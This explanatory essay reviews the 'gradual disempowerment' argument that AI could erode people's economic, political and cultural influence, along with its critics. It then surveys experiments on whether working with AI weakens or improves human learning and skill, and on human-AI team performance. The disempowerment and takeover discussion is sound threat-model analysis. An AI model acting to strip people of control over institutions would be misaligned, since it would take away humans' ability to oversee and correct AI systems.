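*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to AI catastrophe that is slower than the sudden AI takeover many writers imagine and requires no seizure of power. By October 2026, CBS News had brought the argument to general readers in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*.

The argument starts from how people influence institutions. They do it openly when they vote or choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them. A company that needs skilled workers has to pay them enough to stay. A government that depends on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, even if its leaders don't care about them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who co-wrote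 the paper, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025.

AI could weaken this influence in the economy, the state and culture. Companies that keep employing people lose business to companies that use cheaper, better machines, so people lose their wages and, later, their part in deciding what to produce. The government then collects more of its revenue from AI and less from workers, and can staff its offices and eventually its army with machines.

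The cultural part of the argument is less obvious. In the past, a society whose ideas made its members unproductive tended to lose out to its neighbours, which limited how harmful those ideas could become. If machines do the work, a society can stay rich and strong even if it adopts ideas that are bad for people.

Each loss makes the others more likely. People with less money have less political influence, a government that needs them less does less to protect their incomes, and AI-made media may persuade them that it's sensible to hand more decisions to AI. The early steps could look like progress. Duvenaud expects that politicians who rely on AI advice will at first represent their voters better.

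Duvenaud argues that democracy spread because countries with free, educated citizens had better armies and more productive economies. This historical premise has some support. Dizikes (2026), in *Retooling to help democracy revive*, reports that the economist Daron Acemoglu also connects the growth of democratic participation with the growth of the industrial economy, as people tried to claim new rights. Acemoglu's account gives more weight than Duvenaud's to what people demanded, and less to what their rulers needed from them.

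*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, a 2026 position paper, compares the future state with oil states, whose governments depend little on their citizens' work. The paper describes most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are fairly prosperous and spend oil money on schools and universities. But Saudi citizens cannot vote out their rulers, so the comparison supports the prediction that people will lose their political voice more than it supports the prediction that governments will stop educating them.

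### Why fewer people would train

Suppose the voter's daughter is thinking of becoming a hydrologist. Training would cost her $200,000 in fees and lost wages, and would then add $20,000 a year to her pay for 30 years. She would gain $600,000, so the training is well worth the money. If she expects AI to remove the extra pay after five years, she would gain only $100,000 and lose half of what she spent. (This ignores interest.)

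The student has decided not to start the course, but not because using AI has weakened her mind. She may never have used it. Because students choose what to study before they know what their skills will be worth, the expectation of being replaced can empty a course years before any machine can do the work. A government that funds education for growth and tax revenue faces a similar calculation. If trained people no longer produce much of either, the country pays for their education only because it likes having it, as it pays for parks.

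The decline could then reinforce itself. With fewer hydrologists, fewer people can teach the next ones or tell whether the machine's flood forecast is any good. The town has to rely on the machine even more, and the daughter's younger brother sees even less reason to train.

The calculation can also turn out better. An AI tutor that halved the cost of training would let the daughter break even after five years. Her extra pay might last much longer if employers used AI to assist hydrologists instead of replacing them. People also study for reasons other than money, although it's hard to spend ten years on a subject without an income.

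### When even self-improvement is pointless

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) concerns the problem that would remain even if governments shared wealth fairly and machines did exactly what people wanted. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* explains that most earlier utopias were "shallow" in Bostrom's sense, because their inhabitants still faced scarcity and illness, though they dealt with them better than we do.

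According to Hammerton's (2024) review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom calls the loss of nearly all jobs to machines "shallow redundancy" and considers it a relatively superficial problem. He proposes a leisure culture that would teach people to live well without employment, through art, sport, nature, games and conversation, and describes historical precedents for it.

Under "deep redundancy", effort outside work has no practical purpose either. People don't need to exercise if tiny robots condition their bodies during sleep, or to study if an AI can edit knowledge and skills directly into their brains.

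Deep redundancy is compatible with a very able mind, since someone with an edited brain might reason brilliantly and know a great deal. She would lack only a practical reason to work at improving her mind. Bostrom argued in his earlier essay on becoming posthuman that greater ability keeps its value, and that can still be true if nobody has to work for it. But deep redundancy depends on brain-editing technology that doesn't exist. Until it does, a student who wants to understand the causes of the First World War has to study them, even if a machine already understands them well.

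Bostrom considers several remedies. Life could be so full of beauty and absorbing experience that people would hardly miss having a purpose, or an AI could supply "artificial purpose" by designing challenges that make full use of people's enhanced abilities. Arena Magazine's *a solved world* lists others, such as making the universe more interesting, honouring elders' traditions, seeking enchantment, and receiving the "gift of purpose" from a friend who needs something from you personally.

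The gift of purpose seems the most robust of these. If a friend asks Tom to speak at his wedding, a better speech written by a machine won't do, because the friend wants to hear what Tom thinks. Artificial purpose is more fragile, since people may remember that the challenge exists only to occupy them, though crossword solvers know this about their puzzles and don't seem to mind.

Bostrom also asks whether a life needs to be useful to be meaningful. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must aim at the good in a way that produces something of value, which a redundant person cannot do. Bostrom suggests that being a virtuous person who loves and appreciates the good may be enough. A mathematician could then find meaning in a beautiful proof that a machine had discovered, provided she really understood it.

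Hammerton thinks this shows that at least one plausible theory allows for meaning in such a world. But he notes that Bostrom neither defends this theory systematically against its rivals nor explains how to weigh wonderful experiences against a lack of meaning. Without a way to weigh them, nobody can tell whether the remedies are good enough.

### Chess after Deep Blue

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, and a phone can now beat any human player. Yet Chess.com, the largest chess website, announced in December 2022 that it had passed 100 million registered members. That figure overstates the number of regular players, because many people register and never come back, and the pandemic and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* also brought in many newcomers. Still, people plainly keep playing chess even though they can't be the best at it, and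 nearly all of them already knew that some other human could beat them.

Chess is good evidence that people value some kinds of thinking for their own sake, but most skilled work differs from chess because other people need the results. Nobody needs the winning move in a chess game, so a machine that finds it takes nothing away from the players. But a town on a river needs to know how high the water will rise, and it will want the best forecast from any source. If a machine forecast better than a hydrologist, a hydrologist who kept forecasting by hand would be doing it as a hobby.

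Hydrology would be an expensive hobby. Anyone can enjoy chess with a cheap board and a free evening, whereas hydrology takes instruments and years of teaching and fieldwork. The best chess players train for a decade or more, but their families, sponsors and prize money pay for it. The prize money exists because audiences want to see which person wins, and it supports only a small number of players.

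Public money sometimes pays for human abilities that machines surpass. Britain uses government and lottery funds to support more than a thousand Olympic and Paralympic athletes, including cyclists, even though motorbikes are faster. A country could support human historians or mathematicians in the same way, and mathematicians are already arguing about what their work is for. But it would probably support far fewer people than universities now train. This suggests that many people could still do serious thinking as a pastime, but only a few could make it their profession. Like chess champions today, those few would have little influence, because they could not change a government's policy by refusing to work.

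### Whether people would keep a say

Voters could choose to fund a long education for everyone even if it brought no economic return. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of legal company that would let AI agents hold property and be liable for harm, points out that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. They could tax the machines and spend the money on a basic income or schools.

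Voting also differs from forecasting a flood, because a machine cannot consent on a voter's behalf. But a government can stop asking for voters' consent, or ask for it and then find that the government has no real choice about what to do. Duvenaud expects the second outcome. He thinks every party will promise to protect human jobs, but competition with other countries will leave none of them a workable way to do it.

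Duvenaud also predicts that governments will restrict protest. Today most people have jobs and can't block roads all day, and employers need them to move about freely. If 30% or 40% of the population were free all day, he thinks, a state that allowed today's level of civil disobedience would collapse. Wiblin saw a tension in people losing their political freedom because they had become so good at using it, and Duvenaud accepted that description. His prediction is possible, but governments have often responded to such pressure by making concessions.

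In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson criticizes the argument in detail. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but argues that some will still own the companies and machines and receive the income from them. Their spending will then influence what culture the machines produce. He also finds it hard to see how heads of state and the leaders of AI companies could lose control if they had truthful AI advisers to warn them. These leaders are few, so they should be able to coordinate. Davidson therefore expects power to become concentrated in a few people's hands. He guesses that this, or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals, is ten times more likely than well-behaved AI leaving everyone powerless.

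This matters a great deal for humanity's future, but much less for most people's thinking. If a few hundred owners and officials keep control, everyone else's judgement could still count for nothing. Davidson finds that version of the argument much more convincing. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes research finding that the UK's highest earners hold the most wealth and get the smallest share of their income from wages. They would gain most if AI raised the returns on capital.

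Davidson also doubts that handing decisions to AI is necessarily a loss. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a machine that truly served them might do better. Someone who values thinking only for its results should agree, but the voter would still be giving up authorship of the decision.

Duvenaud concedes that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep some small share of the wealth forever. He fears that they would be in a weak position, like the English aristocrats who owned the land before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the new wealth, or the kings who became figureheads. The kings are an awkward example of gradual decline, since Charles I lost a civil war and was executed. The aristocrats are a better example, but most of them stayed comfortable.

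In *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that people who work on one part of society tend to assume another part will solve the problem. An economist may rely on the state to redistribute income, while a political scientist relies on culture to keep the state honest. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but AI reduces all these systems' reliance on people at the same time. This is a good objection to trusting a single safeguard. It doesn't show that all the safeguards will fail together, because they can also strengthen each other. For example, prosperous citizens can defend the democracy that protects their prosperity.

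In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that the argument includes only feedback that makes matters worse. The society it describes slides towards disaster without serious opposition, although historical changes on this scale have usually provoked movements, counter-movements and open conflict. He cites the historian Alex Roland's idea that a technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it.

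Jedlička is right that the argument describes a pressure and not a certain outcome. But strikes have been one of the most effective ways to resist, and they only hurt employers who need the strikers. People's power to resist may be greatest before the problem becomes obvious. Davidson would prefer to deal with such problems as they appear, when people will understand them better and have AI to help. The paper on token taxes recommends passing the tax in advance, while governments still have reasons to care about their citizens. If being needed is an important source of people's power, the case for acting early is stronger, at least for measures that would be hard to win later.

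Some people already expect to have no choice. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, recounts a conversation with a man who builds AI at a big laboratory. He didn't want humanity to become permanently powerless under a benevolent AI, but he could see no other outcome once superintelligence arrives. Jedlička points out that such beliefs can be self-fulfilling, as when customers who expect a sound bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. If students stop training and voters stop arguing because they expect not to matter, they will lose influence they could have kept.

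## Do people think better or worse after working with AI?

After working with AI, people perform better on their own in some experiments and worse in others, and much of the difference seems to depend on what they ask the AI to do. Compared with people who never had it, those who let it produce the answers usually do worse afterwards, while those who use it as a tutor often do better. Supporters of the augmentation view and of the erosion view can therefore each cite good experiments, but they still disagree about which kind of use is normal and whether the harm lasts.

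### Fractions with the answers at hand

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 American adults. In the first, each person received 15 fraction problems. The early ones took one step, such as 5/6 − 1/3, and the later ones took three, such as (5/6 − 1/4) × (3/5 + 1/10). Some participants, chosen at random, had the AI model GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The researchers had given the model every solution, so a person could type "answer?" and copy the reply.

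The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on the same last three problems alone. Pay did not depend on correct answers, and anyone could skip a problem, so the skip rate roughly measures how readily people gave up.

| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: AI group | Solved: no-AI group | Skipped: AI group | Skipped: no-AI group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
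| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment had a flaw that exaggerated the harm. To ensure everyone could do basic fractions, the researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with AI could pass this check by copying the AI's answers. This check and an attention check together removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. Because the weakest people stayed in the AI group but not in the other, there would have been a gap even if the AI had done nothing.

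In the second experiment, everyone solved three easy problems before the AI appeared, and the researchers used those to decide whom to exclude. They also gave the no-AI group a sidebar of worked solutions and removed it when the other group lost the AI, in case losing a sidebar was itself distracting. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 points to 6, which is still unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in skipping was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

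The second version gives better evidence, and it suggests a small loss of accuracy and an uncertain effect on persistence. Both effects appeared again in the third experiment, which used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American college admissions test. All three final tests came right after a 10-to-15-minute session, so nobody knows whether the loss would have lasted until the next day.

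### The people who asked for answers

After the second experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used it. The group's lower score came entirely from the 61% who mainly wanted answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 77% in the no-AI group. The 27% who wanted hints or clarification solved 76%, and the 12% who reported not using the AI solved 89%.

This doesn't prove that asking for answers caused the loss, because the AI was assigned at random but people chose how to use it. Those who had the AI but didn't use it worked through the problems unaided, as the no-AI group did, yet beat that group by 12 points. The AI can hardly have helped them, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with. If such people tend not to use the AI, the people who ask it for answers will include more of those who would have done badly anyway.

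All the groups had done about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, which is evidence against a large difference in ability. But three easy problems are a crude measure of ability, and a poor way to predict who will keep going when the work gets hard.

### Good practice sessions, worse tests

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by running a trial in which they decide which kind of AI each person gets. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes such a trial with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. According to PsyPost, it ran in autumn 2023 over four 90-minute mathematics sessions in about fifty classrooms. The trial used GPT-4, a leading model then but far behind today's.

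Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where some of the researchers work, describes the study's three groups of pupils. One had GPT Base, an ordinary chat interface. Another had GPT Tutor, which used teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. The third had only textbooks and notes. KQED reports that pupils with GPT Base solved 48% more practice problems than the third group but scored 17% lower on a later test without AI. Pupils with GPT Tutor solved 127% more practice problems than the third group but did about as well on the test.

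The hints removed most of the harm but didn't produce a gain. Pupils who had more than doubled their success in practice did no better on the test than pupils who had struggled through with a textbook. Research on desirable difficulties would predict this. A teacher who watched only the practice sessions would have thought GPT Base better than working alone, but pupils who used it did worse on the test.

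Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar loss among programmers. They asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them knew. The Decoder reports that half had an assistant built on GPT-4o, another older model, and half had only the documentation and web search. The AI group scored about 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 65% for the other group, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about debugging, according to Engineer's Codex. This is worrying because programmers need debugging skills to catch an AI's mistakes.

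How much people learned was again related to how they used the assistant. InfoQ (2026) reports scores of 65% or higher for engineers who asked the AI conceptual questions and below 40% for those who had it write the code. Only 26 people had the assistant, though, so each group was a handful of volunteers who chose for themselves how to use it. The researchers work at Anthropic, which sells AI for programming and had no commercial reason to want this result.

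A better-known but small study, by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues in 2025, recorded the brain activity of 54 people while they wrote essays. According to the summary in *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), people who wrote with ChatGPT showed weaker connections between brain areas and had trouble recalling their own arguments. Reduced brain activity is to be expected when a machine writes the essay, and it isn't evidence of lasting damage. The poor recall is more informative, because it suggests that the writers never took in the arguments they left to ChatGPT.

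### Two and a half years of homework

Strömberg, Lei and Wu followed 26,811 pupils in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China for 30 months. They compared pupils who started using AI, choosing their own tools and using them as they liked, with pupils who never used it. After six months of use, homework scores had risen by 18% and the average assignment took 45 minutes instead of 64, but scores in monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Scores in the entrance exams for senior high school and university fell by 24% and 18%. Those losses took about two years to reach their full size, so a short experiment would have missed most of them.

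The losses were concentrated among the 81% of AI users who appeared to have AI do their homework. These pupils finished much sooner than even the fastest non-users, got high marks for the homework and then did badly in exams. AI users who spent as long on their homework as non-users lost little.

There is good reason to doubt the size of the effect. The study relies on pupils' own reports of when they started using AI, collected in a single survey at the end of the period. It also assumes that without AI, their scores would have moved in parallel with those of non-users. A pupil who starts copying answers from AI because he has lost interest in school would break that assumption, since his exam results would have fallen anyway.

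Researchers compare effects on different tests in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely scores are spread. A gain of 0.2 SD would move an average student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile. The loss in the Chinese exams was 1.4 SD. Strömberg and colleagues explain that averaging a pupil's subjects together narrows the spread, and that the loss is about half as large by the more usual measure. Even half would be one of the largest effects in education research, so it is easier to believe that scores fell than that they fell by this much.

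In the same data, pupils' loss after five months of AI use fell from around 25% in early 2023 to around 16% by June 2025, perhaps because pupils or teachers were adapting. But the World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* warns that unsupervised use on this scale could outweigh the gains from the Bank's controlled programmes.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for AI's effects in ten years of records from ALEKS, a commercial mathematics platform, without asking anyone about AI. A student can paste a word problem into a chatbot in seconds, but a problem that requires reading a graph and moving points on the screen is harder to hand over. If students were using AI, their time on word problems should have fallen relative to their time on graph problems after ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

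Almost three years later, the relative time had fallen by 26.9% among college students and 31.3% among high-school students, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds. On a separate placement test, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised, so they had not simply become quicker at mathematics.

On supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so such a fall would take a score of 60% to about 53%. On unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which would take 60% to about 74%. It is hard to think of a cause other than AI that would lower supervised results while raising unsupervised ones.

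However, the researchers did not observe anyone using AI, and the study times and test results come from different groups of students. The margin of error on the 25% fall is also wide, from 2% to 44%. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform, and the fifth has been an intern there.

### Trials in which people learned more

Several recent trials found that people who had used AI did better afterwards when working without it. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students at an American college 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. About half of them could use ordinary ChatGPT (GPT-4o). On a test straight afterwards, without AI, those students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, or 0.28 SD. A week later they were still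 3.9 points ahead, or 0.21 SD, and they wrote somewhat better essays unaided. The later results are less certain, since chance would produce a gap in test scores that large about 7% of the time.

Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies of AI and learning and found a modest average gain of 0.19 SD, with a margin of error from 0.08 to 0.29. But many of these studies used AI designed or restricted for teaching, so we can't tell from the average what happens when a student uses an ordinary chatbot alone.

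*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial, which covered 7,200 students in 55 classes in subjects such as statistics and forecasting. The researchers asked instructors to design AI tools for their own classes and gave them technical help. Some built coaches that answered questions with questions, and others built simulated clients for students to interview. Most required students to attempt a problem before they saw the answer. The researchers randomly assigned each class to get its tools either immediately or a term later.

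On exams without AI, mostly on paper and under supervision, students with the tools gained 0.32 SD, enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. The true effect could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.59 because the analysis covered only 44 class-terms, and the trial was too small to show which designs worked. Students in the other classes could presumably use ordinary chatbots on their own, so the trial may compare well-designed AI with students' usual habits rather than with no AI. Instructors who join such a project may also be unusually keen teachers.

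General-purpose AI models can tutor well with only short instructions, as *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) found. The study's 2,383 participants, mostly students, were preparing for the GRE, an American test for graduate school. They took a practice test, spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then took another test alone. Those with an AI tutor gained about 6 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. Overall, their gains were statistically equivalent to those from expert human tutors, although the researchers could not establish this for the verbal section alone. One of the AI tutors that matched the humans cost about seven cents a session.

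The company Handshake AI ran the study, and participants took the second test immediately after the tutoring. The comparison also favours AI because the people watching videos did not practise during that hour. The trial is good evidence that AI can substitute for a human tutor, but it doesn't show that people learn more from an hour with AI than from an hour with a book of practice questions.

In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi report a smaller trial with 165 pupils at five British secondary schools. Expert tutors checked every message the AI drafted and approved 76.4% with almost no changes. Pupils tutored this way did at least as well as those who chatted with human tutors. This is a promising way to spread a good tutor's time over more pupils, but a pupil using AI alone at home has nobody to check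 the other quarter of the messages.

### Does it matter how people use it?

Contractor and Reyes read their students' conversations with ChatGPT and grouped the users by what the AI did. For 61% of them, it only worked with the student, mostly by explaining things. For 9% it only did the work for them, and for 27% it did both. The students who had it only do the work handed in essays that were 1.5 standard deviations better on the day, but they had lost the whole advantage when they wrote alone a week later. That group was only about half a dozen people, however.

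Experiments that assign people a way of working with AI are more convincing. Contractor and Reyes found six in which everyone had the same AI tool and the researchers steered some people towards learning with it. In four, including the Turkish trial, this raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD. One of the four had pupils take notes, and another gave students a structured series of prompts. In a fifth experiment, students learned no more from a specially designed tutor than from ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't improve their exam results. So the way people use AI affects what they learn, but telling them to use it well may not be enough.

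*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) examined what people typed to an AI coach. Adults played the last part of a board game with the coach, which would reveal the best move to anyone who asked, and then played similar positions alone. Among the 111 people who played Othello, those who more often explained their own thinking to the coach later played better alone (a correlation of 0.36, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Those who more often asked for the move played better with the coach but worse without it (a correlation of −0.22).

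As a group, the Othello players who had used AI later played no better or worse than 100 people who never had it, although they rated their own success higher. Players who thought aloud in at least 40% of their messages beat the no-AI group by about 1.8 discs on a 64-square board. Nobody told them to think aloud, so they may just be people who pay more attention to the board. The researchers also reworded real messages and found that the AI gave more direct answers to more direct requests. Wording therefore changes the help a person receives, but the researchers did not test whether it changes how well that person plays later.

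In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied the price of AI help. Their 124 participants arranged six objects according to a set of clues, earning one point towards a bonus for each solved puzzle. Some could give up a fraction of a point to learn where one object belonged. Between the first and last rounds, both without AI, people who never had this option improved by 1.95 correct objects a minute, compared with 1.66 for those offered expensive help and 1.32 for those offered cheap help. This is the order we would expect if AI help eroded skill, but differences this small could easily be due to chance.

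The number of requests did not predict improvement once the researchers accounted for effort. People who spent longer working on each puzzle before asking improved more. This fits the difference between Anna and Tom, the two students with the same essay to write. Tom can consult the AI as often as he likes, as long as he first tries to find the weak step himself.

### Why the results point both ways

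The simplest explanation for the losses is missed practice. Someone who copies 49/120 from an AI sidebar hasn't practiced finding a common denominator, while someone working without AI has done it a dozen times. That difference alone could produce the gap in the fraction experiments, even if using AI didn't impair anyone's ability to think.

Liu and colleagues suggest that AI also changes how much effort people expect a task to take. After several answers that arrive in seconds, two minutes of arithmetic feels long, so the person asks again, and the next problem feels even longer. People who never work alone may also fail to discover what they are capable of. Both effects are plausible and would matter more than missed practice, because they could extend beyond fractions to everything else a person finds hard. But the researchers measured neither directly. The best evidence for them is the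 extra skipping, which was weakest in the better fractions experiment.

The gains come mainly from explanation and feedback. A stuck student who might have given up without AI can get help with one step and go on to the next. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students with ChatGPT spent a little less of their time writing and a little more reading and searching, and they enjoyed the task more. In the trial at 19 universities, students most often praised the AI for practice and exam preparation, including its supply of "endless problems".

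Whether a group gains or loses on average then depends on how many of its members hand over the work to AI. Only 9% of the American college students handed it over entirely, and the group gained. Among the adults in the second fraction experiment, 61% mainly asked for answers, and the group lost slightly. Among the Chinese pupils who used AI, 81% appeared to outsource their homework, and the loss was large. The three studies defined these subgroups differently, so the comparison is rough.

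Motives may explain part of the difference. The college students knew a test was coming, and each correct answer improved their chance of winning $100. The adults solving fractions had no such reason to learn, and didn't know they would lose the AI. But even a very important exam seems to do little to deter pupils from outsourcing their homework when it is far off. Most of the Chinese pupils did so, although their exams would decide which schools and universities they could attend.

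### Failing to learn and losing a skill

Almost all of this evidence concerns people learning less than they could have, rather than deskilling, which means losing an ability one already had. The engineers who did badly on the Trio quiz had never known Trio, so they had not forgotten it. Even the adults who copied answers to fraction problems may not have lost any skill. They did worse on the last three problems than on the easy ones at the start, but the last three were harder.

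The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths called adenomas. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced AI that highlights possible growths, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of procedures. In the three months afterwards, they did so in 22.4% of the procedures they performed without AI. If AI caused that fall, it is serious, because a missed adenoma can turn into cancer.

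The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign anyone to AI, so the patients may have differed between the periods, or something else at the centres may have changed. The review calls the result an early signal and found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

A newer trial in Norway did not find the same loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of procedures before they had AI and in 27.2% after the researchers took it away. The seven less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards, but the final rate was no real improvement on the first once the researchers allowed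 for differences between patients.

The Norwegian trial doesn't rule out a moderate loss among experienced doctors. It makes a loss as large as the one in the Polish study look unlikely in that group, although the two studies counted different growths. The trial was small, and three of the less experienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last period.

Some experts may even learn from AI. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to see why a draft was good. The evidence that AI takes away skills people already have is therefore thin and mixed, while the evidence that beginners learn less when AI does their work is fairly strong. A profession could still lose skills this way, because its beginners eventually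 have to replace its experts.

### A trial that would settle it

Trattner (2026), in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, sets out how to test whether people who check facts with AI become better at checking facts. Researchers would assign people at random to four groups:

- **Answer first:** the AI gives its verdict and explanation straight away.
- **Evidence first:** the AI shows the evidence and asks for the person's own judgement before it gives the same verdict.
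- **Practice without AI:** people check similar claims themselves.
- **No extra practice:** people spend the same time on something unrelated.

After a delay, everyone would judge new claims without AI. The claims have to be new because people could do well on old ones by remembering the answers.

The last two groups make it possible to distinguish learning less from losing a skill. Suppose everyone starts at 50% correct. Later, the people with no extra practice still score 50%, those who practised alone score 65%, and those who used AI score 58%. The AI users have learned something, but less than they would have by practising alone. If they had scored 43% instead, below both their starting point and the group with no practice, they would have lost some of their skill. A study with only one comparison group could mistake learning less for losing skill.

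To test the hopeful case, such a trial would have to last a year or two, since the Chinese entrance exam results suggest that losses can build up slowly. People would have to use the AI at home, unsupervised and for their own purposes, because the question is what happens by default. Researchers would have to count everyone assigned to each group, including people who ignored the tutor or got it to give them answers. Besides school subjects, they would need to test how well people judge evidence, a skill that matters far more than fractions to a voter weighing a claim about flood walls.

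It may already be too late to find a large group of students who will avoid AI for two years. But a company could randomly assign its users to a chatbot that answers immediately or one that first asks what they think, and let them change the setting. The hopeful case would be much stronger if most people kept the second setting and reasoned better without AI two years later. If most switched it off within a week, better tutors would mainly help people who already wanted to learn.

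## Do people add anything once machines are stronger?

On average, people do better work with AI than without it, but the two together do worse than the better partner would have done alone. Suppose a clerk gets 60% of insurance claims right alone and 75% right with an AI's help, while the AI alone gets 85% right. A study that compared only the clerk's two scores would report a gain of 15 points, without showing that the clerk and AI together scored 10 points lower than the AI alone.

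The clerk performs better with the tool than without it, which supports the augmentation view. But that doesn't explain why the employer would keep him, which is what people who hold the displacement view want to know. To answer them, defenders of human judgement need evidence of synergy, where a person and an AI together outperform whichever of them does better alone.

### What 420 papers found

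The largest collection of evidence is a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of other studies. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The agents repeat the search as new papers appear. The October 2026 run covered 1,955 results from 420 peer-reviewed papers on generative AI.

Some experiments count correct diagnoses and others measure minutes per task, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*. This is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a slight correction for small samples. If people average 50 points alone and 58 with AI, and the standard deviation is 15, then *g* is about 8 ÷ 15 = 0.53.

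That is the average result for people with AI compared with people alone. It would put a typical person with AI ahead of about 70% of people without it. But compared with the better of the two partners, the teams' average *g* was −0.35, which would put a typical team at about the 36th percentile of the better partner's scores.

The same three researchers had found much the same pattern in 2024, with a *g* of 0.64 against people alone and −0.23 against the better partner. Most of the AI in those experiments was older and not generative, and the two analyses have almost no studies in common, so the shortfall isn't limited to one generation of machines. It may not have grown either, since the margin of error around the new figure, −0.52 to −0.18, includes the 2024 figure.

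The evidence on synergy is much thinner than the total of 420 papers suggests. Only 54 experiments tested the AI alone, and they supplied 171 of the results. Leaving out eight unusual experiments shrinks the shortfall from −0.35 to −0.20. Results also vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular office or hospital. And because the analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, it provides little evidence about the leading models of late 2026.

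Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. A plausible reason is that the person then supplies something the AI lacks, as when a hydrologist measures a culvert while an AI runs the flood model. A hydrologist who only adjusts the AI's forecast may be adding errors. But Vaccaro and colleagues only compared existing studies, and tasks that are easy to divide may suit teams for other reasons, so researchers still need to test in an experiment whether dividing the work helps.

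Synergy is also a limited measure of success. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that nobody can tell whether a team has achieved it until they know the right answers. Two very poor judges achieve synergy if they are slightly less poor together, and so does a team that spends hours on a tiny improvement.

### A thousand houses

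Whether a person can improve on a stronger AI depends on how the two settle disagreements. Suppose an engineer and an AI each judge which of 1,000 houses would flood in a severe storm. The engineer is right 70% of the time and the AI 85%. Their errors are independent, so she does just as well on the houses the AI gets wrong as on the others.

They are both right about 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% of the houses. Only the engineer is right about 0.70 × 0.15 = 10.5%, and only the AI is right about 0.30 × 0.85 = 25.5%. They therefore disagree about 36%. If they keep every answer they agree on, and she settles a share *q* of the disagreements correctly, then

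team accuracy = 59.5% + 36% × *q*.

To beat the AI's 85%, she must settle more than 25.5 ÷ 36, or about 71%, of the disagreements correctly. She would get exactly that share right by always siding with the AI, so she has to know something about when it fails. A better AI makes this much harder:

| Per 1,000 houses | AI right 85% of the time | AI right 98% of the time |
|---|---:|---:|
| Both right | 595 | 686 |
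| Only the engineer right | 105 | 14 |
| Only the AI right | 255 | 294 |
| Both wrong | 45 | 6 |
| Disagreements | 360 | 308 |
| Share she must settle correctly to match the AI | 71% | 95% |

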